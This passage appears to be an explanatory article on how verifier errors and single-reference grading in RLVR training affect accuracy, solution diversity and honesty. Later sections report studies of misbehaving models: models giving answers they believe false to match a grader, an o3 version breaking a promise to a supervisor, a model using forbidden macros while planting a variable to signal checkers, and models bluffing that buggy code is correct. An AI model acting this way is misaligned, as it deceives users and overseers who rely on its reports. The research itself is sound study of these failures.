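During training, the model earned more than twice as much reward from the wrong answers as from the correct ones, because the wrong answers were its own typical mistakes. Its responses also became shorter than those of the model trained on correct answers. It did slightly better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but with several attempts its solve rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower.

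Using random numbers as reference answers did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is surprising, because a policy should rarely match a random number. A possible reason is that a single accidental match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, so training strongly reinforces a bad guess.

Zhu and Kang also studied real annotation errors, using questions that a model must translate into database queries. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used data set, and corrected errors in 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. The researchers used a version of the test set that others had independently corrected, so that errors in the test questions wouldn't distort the comparison.

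### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

In April 2026, a team led by Andreas Plesner concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreement between this claim and findings such as Zhu and Kang's comes from differences in the errors, the training setup and the models.

Plesner's team trained models to write code and deliberately reversed some of the verifier's verdicts. When they reversed every verdict in up to 15% of groups, the best score stayed within 2 points of a run without errors. When they reversed 10% of individual verdicts instead, it fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, reversing all eight verdicts leaves the rewards identical, so the group produces no update. Reversing only one verdict gives that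 correct answer an advantage of −2.65. Errors from real verifiers fall between these two cases, since they cluster by question but don't always affect the whole group.

Even in this study, one verifier was not good enough. The best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as the grader, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Conclusions about robustness also depend on whether a trained model is compared with its starting accuracy or with the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct rewards. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%, about 4 points higher. Lv and colleagues took this as evidence of robustness, because the model kept most of its improvement. Zhu and Kang drew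 a different conclusion from similar losses. When half of the reference answers were wrong, the five modified training algorithms they tested finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct answers.

The training setup also affects how much random errors hurt. In theory, such errors only slow learning, but a fixed run length or a penalty for drifting from the original model can turn the delay into a permanent loss. *Noise-corrected GRPO* used both and reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors. Its runs also left out GRPO's usual clipping of large changes. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points.

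Models also differ in how much error they can withstand. In Lv's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of the questions, even though J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve even when the rewards carry no information. In one study, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards.

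One possible reason is that the model's original training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could fill in the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so apparent robustness to verifier errors may partly reflect what these models had learned in their original training.

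*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) extended the claim to medical, legal and financial questions, with model graders scoring responses against rubrics instead of reference answers. Three frontier models judged Qwen3 models trained with different graders. Grading with Gemma 4 26B cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. On average, the models trained with it scored only 0.010 below those trained with the best grader in each setting, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

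A grader's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict how well training went. Of two graders used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, GPT oss 20B agreed with the frontier models more often than Grok 4.20, but led to a lower score (0.37 against 0.46). Plesner and colleagues suggest one reason is that GRPO depends on how a grader ranks the responses in a group, which overall agreement doesn't measure directly. Training with a very weak grader could even lower a model's score. The smallest Qwen3 model ended well below its starting score after training with LFM2 24B, which had the lowest agreement of the graders they highlight.

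These results show that an inexpensive grader can be a good choice, but not that grading errors are harmless. The researchers selected Gemma 4 26B after seeing how the trained models scored, and they never trained a model with one of the frontier graders, so they could not measure how much the cheaper graders lowered accuracy. They also did not separate false negatives from false positives.

There is much less evidence on the false negatives that rule-based verifiers naturally make. Gupta and Joshi classify the effect of these errors as a delay followed by lower final accuracy. They base this on experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which models trained with Prime Verifier alone finished 2.6 to 2.8 points below models whose verifier also caught many of Prime Verifier's wrongful rejections.

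## Does single-reference grading make solutions less varied?

Single-reference grading probably makes solutions less varied, but models trained with RLVR lose variety even when the verifier accepts every correct solution. A drop in variety after training therefore doesn't by itself show that single-reference grading caused it.

The earlier task of finding two primes that add up to 24 has three correct answers: 5 and 19, 7 and 17, and 11 and 13. Each is a solution mode, meaning one of several substantively different correct solutions to the same task. A model may end up giving only 11 and 13 because the verifier rejected the other two pairs, but this can also happen when the verifier accepts all three.

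### Why variety falls even with a fair verifier

The RLVR objective is indifferent to which correct solution a policy gives. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove this in a few lines. If C is the set of correct responses to a question x, the average reward is

J(π) = Σ_{y ∈ C} π(y | x)

This is the total probability that the policy gives a correct response. Its maximum is 1, reached whenever the policy never gives a wrong answer. A policy that always answers 11 and 13 reaches the maximum, and so does one that gives each correct pair a third of the time. The reward gives no reason to prefer either policy.

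The narrowing comes from sampling. A policy learns from its own rollouts, so the solutions it already gives most often get the most reinforcement. For two correct solutions y₁ and y₂, Lochab and colleagues derive how one update changes the ratio of their probabilities on average:

E[Δ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂))] = η A⁺ K (π(y₁) − π(y₂))

Here η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct rollout and K is the number of rollouts. If y₁ is more common than y₂, the right-hand side is positive, so the gap tends to widen, and a wider gap grows faster. Even if the two start out equally common, chance differences in the first few groups can open a gap. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts, so training rarely reinforces it and its probability is unlikely to recover.

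The formula treats each solution as a separate option, but a real model's solutions share parameters, so the formula describes a tendency, not an exact rate. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a matching pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, its single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

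### Counting different correct solutions

Success over many attempts is an indirect measure of variety, because it also depends on accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ModeBench, a benchmark that measures variety directly. Its verifiers determine whether an answer is correct and which solution mode it belongs to, so no language model has to judge whether two answers really differ.

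| Task | What counts as a different solution | Average number of known solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph so that linked points differ | A different colouring | 6.3 |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | A different calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Write a function that returns a factor of each input | A different list of factors | 229.4 |
| Solve an equation using steps from a menu | A different series of intermediate equations | 5.0 |
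| Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients | 18.2 |

The main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same question use different solutions:

diversity = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. The result is 0 if all correct answers use the same solution and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two solutions. Wrong answers don't enter the calculation, so a model can't score higher just by being right more often.

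d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three RLVR algorithms, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the function-writing task, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the algorithms it did so for as few as 22. Averaged across tasks, diversity fell by about 99% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 51% to 65% in two larger ones. Since the verifiers accepted every valid solution, missing references can't explain these losses.

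Leading models also give little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of the harder colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct. But 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical, compared with about 19% if the model had chosen evenly among the valid colourings. The researchers tested only the finished model, so the result doesn't show which part of its training reduced the variety. When they removed hints from the prompt for the equation task, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both found more solutions.

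### Replaying each solution

To preserve variety, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution when the policy first finds it. Training regularly raises the probability of these stored examples, giving each solution equal weight no matter how often the policy now produces it. A rare solution is therefore still reinforced even when it doesn't appear in new rollouts.

The table shows averages over the five tasks for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

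| Training method | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 44.4% | 0.004 |
| Replay of the first solution found | 70.7% | 0.218 |
| Replay of every solution found, up to 16 | 79.6% | 0.372 |

Replay increased training time by only 2.4%. Giving the ordinary method 50% more training did not close either gap. Accuracy improved partly because ordinary training had stalled. On the function-writing task, only 1.5% of its groups contained both correct and incorrect rollouts, and the rest provided no signal. Diversity gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-3B, at 0.134 with the same algorithm.

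Replay can store only answers the verifier accepts, so it wouldn't keep a valid answer that differs from a single reference. It also needs a verifier that can distinguish between solutions. On standard mathematics benchmarks, the grader checks only the final answer, so every derivation of that answer counts as the same solution.

### Where the narrowing happens

A model could stop producing a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated these possibilities using Countdown, the task of combining numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a model can calculate 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 7 × (9 − 5) − 4. A program can list every solution and group them by first number and operator.

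In two training runs, accuracy rose while the model found a smaller share of the valid solutions.

| Training run | Step | Accuracy with one attempt | Share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO | 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

Part of the drop in the PPO run came from problems the model stopped solving altogether. But on the 58 problems it solved at both steps, the share of solutions found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%.

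Most of the change occurred before the first operator. Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by a program and measured how likely the model was to write each token. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 up to the first operator, making a typical token about 90 times less likely. After the first operator, it fell by only 0.28, or a factor of about 1.3 in probability.

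The model could still complete many of the solutions it no longer began on its own. Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operator for 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. The step-275 model then reached a valid solution of that type 52.9% of the time, about as often as the step-50 model (47.5%). This suggests that some of the lost variety can be recovered. Blending some of the step-275 model's layers with their step-50 versions raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without reducing accuracy.

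Countdown solutions are short, so the first step largely determines the rest. Later steps matter more in longer mathematical solutions, but Zhou and Li found early narrowing there too. One word problem asks how many cookies Henry baked last year, given how many he has now. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from the current total in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After RLVR, none of its 64 attempts worked backwards, and 53 set up the same kind of equation. A version of OLMo-3 trained in several stages kept all three main approaches to this problem, so such narrowing isn't inevitable.

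### What a single reference adds

When a verifier accepts only one of several valid solutions, the reward itself favours that solution. The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for training that penalises drift from the original model. Let π₀ be the original model, r(y) the reward for response y and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

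The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r(y)/β).

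Suppose the original model answers the prime-number question with 11 and 13 half the time, another valid pair 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If β is 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged.

| Answer | Original model | Verifier accepts every valid pair | Verifier accepts only 11 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
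| 11 and 13 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Another valid pair | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The fair verifier increases both kinds of valid answer in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at 5 to 3. With the single reference, the ratio rises to about 12 to 1. True accuracy is almost the same, at 97% and 95%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the loss of variety.

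A weaker penalty makes the effect stronger. If β is 0.25, the other valid pairs fall to about 1%. Without a penalty, the best policy under the single reference is to answer 11 and 13 every time, while the fair verifier still allows any mix of valid pairs.

Single-reference grading pushes a model towards the reference answer, but this doesn't always reduce variety. If the original model gave the reference answer, 11 and 13, only 10% of the time and the other valid pairs 70% of the time, training with a penalty strength β of 0.5 would bring those shares to about 45% and 43%. With a weaker penalty, the reference answer would come to dominate.

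Single-reference grading changes the proportions of correct solutions only if the verifier rejects some more often than others. If the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers at random, every valid pair would have the same average reward, so their proportions would not change. If it rejected one pair 10 percentage points more often than another, the ratio between them would shift by a factor of exp(0.1/β), or about 1.2 when β is 0.5.

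These figures describe the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Under the formula, a fair verifier leaves the original proportions unchanged, but Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The Choice of Divergence* that training with this penalty produced a single style of solution. When they reversed the direction of the divergence, so that the policy was penalized heavily for dropping anything the original model often wrote, training preserved several styles.

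One likely reason is that a small β provides little protection. In the prime-number example with a fair verifier, a model that gives only 11 and 13 as answers scores about 0.47β below the best mix, which is less than 0.005 when β is 0.01. The self-reinforcing effect of sampling can easily outweigh a gap that small. A stronger penalty can preserve variety but may prevent learning. In ModeBench, a β of 0.3 gave very high diversity on the ingredient task, but the model solved only 20.7% of the equation problems within eight attempts, compared with 81.6% under replay.

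### False negatives and diversity bonuses

Some developers try to maintain variety by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. An ordinary entropy bonus also rewards a variety of wrong answers. In November 2026, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, proposed counting only the responses that the verifier accepts:

H_eff = −Σ_y r(y) π(y) log π(y)

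They call this effective entropy. On problems that two 7-billion-parameter models both solved often, the model trained with this bonus used an average of 2.68 strategies across eight correct solutions, compared with 2.31 for the model trained without it.

Fu and colleagues also worked out what verifier errors do to the bonus. If the errors are random, with a false negative rate of ρ⁻ and a false positive rate of ρ⁺, the bonus becomes on average

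ρ⁺ H_seq + (1 − ρ⁻ − ρ⁺) H_eff

where H_seq is the entropy over all responses. False positives therefore bring back some of the reward for varied mistakes, and false negatives weaken the reward for varied correct answers. With no false positives and a false negative rate of 10%, the bonus is 10% smaller.

Fu and colleagues note that the formula doesn't apply when errors depend on the response, as they do with a single reference. In the prime-number example, if each row of the table is one response, the original model's effective entropy is 0.71 with a fair verifier. The single-reference verifier rejects 37.5% of the correct answers, so the formula would predict 0.44, with both valid answers still contributing. The actual value is 0.35, and all of it comes from the answer "11 and 13", so the bonus gives no support to the correct answer that the verifier rejects.

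Fu and colleagues tested this by training a smaller model with random grading errors. Rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered its average accuracy from 50.6% to 49.9% with the bonus and from 48.4% to 47.8% without it. They did not report how varied the solutions were in these runs.

### Evidence on the number of references

None of these studies varied only the number of references a verifier accepts during reinforcement learning and measured diversity. Zhou and Li came closest with an experiment in supervised training, where a model imitates worked examples instead of learning from rewards. When they increased the number of solutions shown for each Countdown problem from one to eight, the share of valid solutions the model could find rose from 47.1% to 76.6%.

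The replay experiment is a similar comparison within reinforcement learning. Replaying every solution found gave a diversity score 0.155 higher than replaying only the first (95% confidence interval 0.071 to 0.239). But the verifier accepted all valid solutions in both versions, so neither penalised valid alternatives.

The claim that single-reference grading itself reduces variety therefore rests on the derivation and indirect evidence. Egashira and colleagues observed models abandoning an answer format that the verifier rejected, which shows that the pressure can work as the formula predicts. How much this pressure reduces the variety of methods in ordinary training is still unknown.

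### Formats, methods and viewpoints

Losing a format may do no harm, since a model that always writes 1/2 instead of 0.5 can still solve the same problems. But a change of form can matter to users. For example, one of Egashira and colleagues' verifiers led a model to answer in Chinese.

An answer's format can also depend on the method used to reach it. Suppose the task is to integrate sin 2x. Substituting u = 2x gives −½ cos 2x + C. Rewriting sin 2x as 2 sin x cos x and substituting u = sin x gives sin² x + C. Both are correct because they differ only by a constant. If one is the reference, a verifier that checks whether an answer equals the reference would reject the other. Since GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, it would discourage the method along with the final expression. When all methods lead to the same final answer, a final-answer verifier does not directly favor one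 method over another.

The loss of methods matters most when circumstances change. If the prime-number task later ruled out 13, a model that knew only 11 and 13 would fail. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by removing one option, such as a colour or an ingredient, after the models had answered. They compared sets of four correct answers, so that differences in accuracy would not decide the result. With replay added to one of the algorithms, the chance that at least one of the four answers still worked rose by 19.7 percentage points on the colouring task and 9.8 points on the ingredient task. It rose by only 0.1 points on the equation task, where replay had barely increased variety.

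More variety isn't always better, because a solution can pass the verifier and still be risky or expensive. But on questions where people reasonably disagree, losing an alternative could mean losing a viewpoint. If the reference essay favours road charges, a grader that rewards agreement with the reference would discourage well-argued essays against them. The same formula would apply, but none of these experiments measured the loss of viewpoints.

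## Does it teach models to say what the grader expects?

Single-reference grading rewards a model for matching the reference, even when the model has good reason to think the reference is wrong. There is evidence that models memorise wrong references, and that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks a grader rewards. However, the main study of the latter effect did not cover wrong references.

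Suppose the question is how many countries use the euro. Bulgaria became the 21st in January 2026. A model assigns an 80% probability to 21 being correct, but the question resembles others from an older data set, so the model predicts that the reference answer is 20.

| Answer | Probability that it is true | Probability that it matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 80% | 35% |
| 20 | 15% | 60% |
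| Another number | 5% | 5% |

The last column gives the average reward for each answer if a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Answering 21 earns 0.35 and answering 20 earns 0.60, so the model gets a higher average reward by giving an answer it rates as probably false.

The model can learn the behaviour without doing this calculation, or reasoning about a grader at all, as long as something in the questions indicates which references are likely to be wrong. If many references in a data set are out of date, rollouts with outdated answers will often get positive advantages, and training will make such answers more likely.

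### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most likely to be true. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that is not truthful. In the euro example, the model considers 21 most likely to be true, so answering 20 would be dishonest even if 20 turned out to be true.

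Developers usually can't see what a model believes, so they can't reward honesty directly, but rewarding true answers can have the same effect. If a referee is paid for each correct call and an infallible video review checks them all, the referee does best by making the call that seems most likely to be right. Likewise, if a verifier had perfect references, the model would do best by answering 21 in the euro example, because it expects that answer to be rewarded 80% of the time.

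Random errors in the references need not change this. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model is 80% sure of A. If the reference gives the wrong one with probability e, then

P(reference is A) = 0.8(1 − e) + 0.2e = 0.8 − 0.6e

P(reference is B) = 0.2(1 − e) + 0.8e = 0.2 + 0.6e

The honest answer, A, has the higher expected reward as long as e is below 50%. With an error rate of 15%, A would match the reference 71% of the time.

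The incentive changes when the model can predict the errors. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" model is dishonest. Such a model always chooses the answer with the highest expected reward, so where it can predict a mistake, it gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own. Under the theorem's definition, a single dishonest answer makes a model dishonest. The theorem also assumes an ideal model, so it doesn't indicate how often a real one would answer dishonestly.

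Even perfect references in training can't guarantee honesty. Suppose a model learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every label is right, a model that reports its own judgement earns the same rewards as one that predicts the engineer's label. The two would differ only on code with bugs the engineer would miss, and the training data contains no such code. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no other basis for choosing between these models may produce either. Real training methods may favour one, but the proof doesn't show which.

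If a question appears repeatedly in training, the model can also memorise a wrong reference answer, even one that no one could have predicted from the question.

### The model that kept writing 48

One problem used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24 cm², but the problem was mislabeled, so training gave a higher reward for 48. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes part of a transcript in which the model alternates between the two answers. It calculates 24, writes 48, and comments, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Near the end, it correctly derives 24 from −½S = −12, then gives 48 as its final answer.

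Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and often found it on problems with incorrect labels. Its researchers examined this transcript with an attribution graph, which traces a model's output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph linked the answer 48 to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. The researchers also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, to a token in the problem statement. One of its descriptions included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

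This evidence suggests that the model had memorised 48 but could still work out 24. In an experiment in *Reason to Rote* (2025), a model trained on reasoning problems with some wrong labels first learned to give correctly reasoned answers to many of the mislabelled problems, and only later in the same run memorised the wrong labels.

Reinforcement learning could teach a model a wrong reference answer even if the model rarely gave it at first, because GRPO strongly reinforces a lone rollout that matches the reference. The reference answer of 48 is twice the right answer, so a model could plausibly produce it occasionally by mishandling a factor of one half.

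Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview estimated that answer thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts. This was around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for that model. Claude Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right output, but it sometimes returned an empty answer.

Anthropic also found thrashing in other situations, such as when the model was trying to write a variable name in code, so wrong labels are not the only cause. The company now thinks memorised sequences of any kind can produce the behaviour.

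The 0.01% figure counts only transcripts with a visible struggle, so it doesn't show how many wrong references a model has learned. If a model had memorised 48 and gave that answer immediately, the transcript would not be counted. The interpretability evidence for a memorised wrong label comes from a single transcript.

It is unclear whether the final answer of 48 was dishonest. If the model's calculation represents what it believed, the answer was dishonest, though apparently not on purpose. But if the model had also stored 48 as the standard answer, it may not have had one clear belief for its answer to match.

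### Memorisation or pleasing the grader?

A model could also give a wrong reference answer because it has worked out what the grader will reward. In principle, changing the model's beliefs about the grader could distinguish this from memorisation. If the model believed the grader now rewarded 24, a model seeking reward should switch to 24, while one that had memorised 48 would probably keep writing it.

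The Opus 4.6 transcript fits memorisation better. The "say 48" feature was active before the model began to reason, and the model described 48 as an accident. The later cases with variable names also suggest memorisation, since repeatedly writing the wrong name is unlikely to please a grader.

The best evidence for deliberate grader-pleasing comes from a different kind of task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and an honest one behave the same way when the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader to tell them apart.

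Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Giving the leaders the opposite preference mattered because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might assume its developers wanted the same thing.

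Højmark and colleagues applied this method to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
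|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it was trained on the documents, so the training mainly made it much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports, also found a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

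The researchers found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model became more likely to follow the grader's preference over those of users or developers, on average across 14 evaluations. Its choices between other authorities changed much less.

A model may also respond to a grader without mentioning it. When Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, the model used them anyway and added an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text described the variable as a signal to "potential checkers", but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Anthropic did not test whether this internal activity influenced what the model wrote.

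None of this shows that wrong references make models more likely to please graders. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run and did not vary the accuracy of the references. Grading errors may have contributed to the trend, but it could have appeared with perfect references too. Satisfying the grader earns rewards even when the grader is always right. To isolate the effect of wrong references, researchers would need to train models on the same tasks with different rates of reference errors and compare how reward-seeking the models became.

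### No credit for "I don't know"

Single-reference grading can discourage honesty even when the reference is correct. Under all-or-nothing matching, "I don't know" and a wrong guess both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. If a model answers "I don't know" in seven of eight rollouts and guesses correctly in the other, training reinforces the guess and discourages the other seven answers.

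The verifier also gives no credit for stating uncertainty accurately. If it checks only the final answer, a model that is 60% sure earns the same reward whether it mentions its doubts or claims to be certain. If the model includes its doubts in the final answer, a rule-based verifier may reject the answer because it no longer matches the reference.

A model also gets no reward for correctly objecting to a flawed question. Suppose a question asks how long a 120 km journey takes, but a copying error has removed the speed, and the reference answer is still 2 hours. A model that points out the missing information gets 0, while one that assumes a speed of 60 km/h gets 1. Grading with rubrics can also penalise a correct refusal.

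These incentives could make a model sound more certain than it is. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Grading may have contributed, but so may other parts of training.

### When does bluffing pay?

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when a claim is rewarded without being checked. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. If it answers "correct", it is rewarded without any check, to imitate tests that miss a bug. A model that bluffs by calling a buggy function "correct" therefore always earns the reward.

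Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a valid counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. On a buggy function, the honest answer is a counterexample, which gets an average reward of pr, while bluffing with "correct" gets b. The honest answer has the higher average reward when pr is greater than b. One of the models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b for honesty to be the better strategy.

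Suppose the model gives the honest verdict on a buggy function with probability h, and training samples n rollouts. The average push towards the honest verdict is then

(n − 1) h(1 − h)(pr − b)

The sign of pr − b determines the direction of the push. The push weakens as h approaches 0, because almost every rollout is then a bluff and few groups contain an honest attempt for comparison. A model that has learned to bluff nearly all the time may therefore be slow to return to honest attempts, even if they start to earn more reward than bluffs.

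Training on correct functions makes honesty harder to maintain. The verdict "correct" is right for these functions, but reinforcing it also makes the model more likely to give it for buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov's full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here κ measures the influence of the correct functions, and p̃ is p reweighted toward the functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. Because κ starts large and then falls, a model just above the threshold may bluff more at first and less later.

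The success rate p can also rise as the model gets better at finding valid evidence. The "race" in the title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffing. To test the effect of the improvement, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards on a logic task where the honest verdict again required evidence. One used a checker that rewarded valid evidence. The other was a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start. When pr/b was 0.95, slightly too low for honesty to earn more than bluffing, all four models trained with the checker became less honest and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts in 68% to 85% of cases. All four models trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing, because better evidence did not increase their reward.

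This suggests that false negatives could make a model less honest. If the checker wrongly rejected 10% of the valid counterexamples in the Python task, p would fall from 0.735 to about 0.66. The reward for a valid counterexample would then have to be more than 1.51 times the reward for "correct", instead of 1.36 times. The experiments did not test this directly.

Raising the reward for honest verdicts helps only up to a point. When pr/b was 3, two code models called about half of all correct functions buggy. On a harder version of the logic task, starting with a high reward and then reducing it worked better. In three runs with this schedule, the model stayed at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92. When training used that ratio from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was no higher than 47% after 160 steps.

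Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the easier logic task. The probe could still identify the right verdict after the model had begun to bluff, so the model had not simply lost track of the truth. This is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a wrong answer alone. However, the models were small, and the researchers had deliberately designed the reward to favor bluffing.

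### Rewarding uncertainty

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a reward for "I don't know" on school mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a reward of b whenever it gave this response and r when its answer matched the reference. Before reinforcement learning, 70.1% of the answers it attempted were correct. If r was 1, "I don't know" would therefore earn more reward than an average attempt whenever b was above about 0.70.

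The results broadly fit this threshold. The model kept answering when pr/b was above 1, but when the ratio was low enough, every run ended with the model answering at most 20% of the test problems. Rewarding "I don't know" too generously can therefore teach a model to give up on problems it could usually solve. False negatives make this more likely, because rejecting 10% of correct answers would lower the threshold for b from 0.70 to 0.63. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how many problems the model answered, but not whether it abstained on the ones it would have got wrong.

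Rewarding "I don't know" also can't correct the incentive created by a predictable wrong reference. In the euro example, no reward for abstaining makes the honest answer, 21, the best choice, because 21 scores 0.35 on average and 20 scores 0.60. If "I don't know" scores 0.50, the best response is still 20. If it scores 0.70, the best response is "I don't know", even though the model is 80% sure of the right answer.

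Another approach is to reward accurate confidence. Friedl and colleagues discuss proper scoring rules, which pay forecasters so that they do best by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. One such rule asks for a confidence c between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty of (v − c)², where v is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. If the chance of a match is m, the average penalty is

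m(1 − c)² + (1 − m)c²

This is smallest when c = m. With perfect references and a verifier that recognises every correct answer, m is the model's probability of being right, so the rule rewards honest confidence. But if the reference may be wrong, m is only the probability of matching it. In the euro example, the model would do best to report 35% confidence in 21, even though it is 80% sure that 21 is correct.

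If the reward is 1 for a match minus this penalty, a model that reports the confidence that maximizes its reward receives m² on average. Answering 20 with 60% confidence would give an average reward of 0.36, compared with about 0.12 for answering 21 with 35% confidence. The model would still get a higher reward by giving the answer it believes is false, and its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated to the reference.

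## Does better equivalence checking solve the problem?

Better equivalence checking can fix most of the rejections that come from differences of form, at least in mathematics. In training experiments, using a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based verifier rejects has usually raised average scores by about two to four points. But the rechecking model also accepts some wrong answers, and a policy can learn to exploit these mistakes. Better equivalence checking can't help when the reference is wrong or when a task has several different solutions.

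### From an interval to an inequality

Suppose the problem is to find the real values of k for which the equation (x + 1)² = k + 5 has no real solution. The reference answer is the interval (−∞, −5), and the response ends with k < −5 in a box. Xu and colleagues list this mismatch among the false negatives of rule-based verifiers. A layered checker can handle it by running up to five checks and stopping as soon as the answer passes one.

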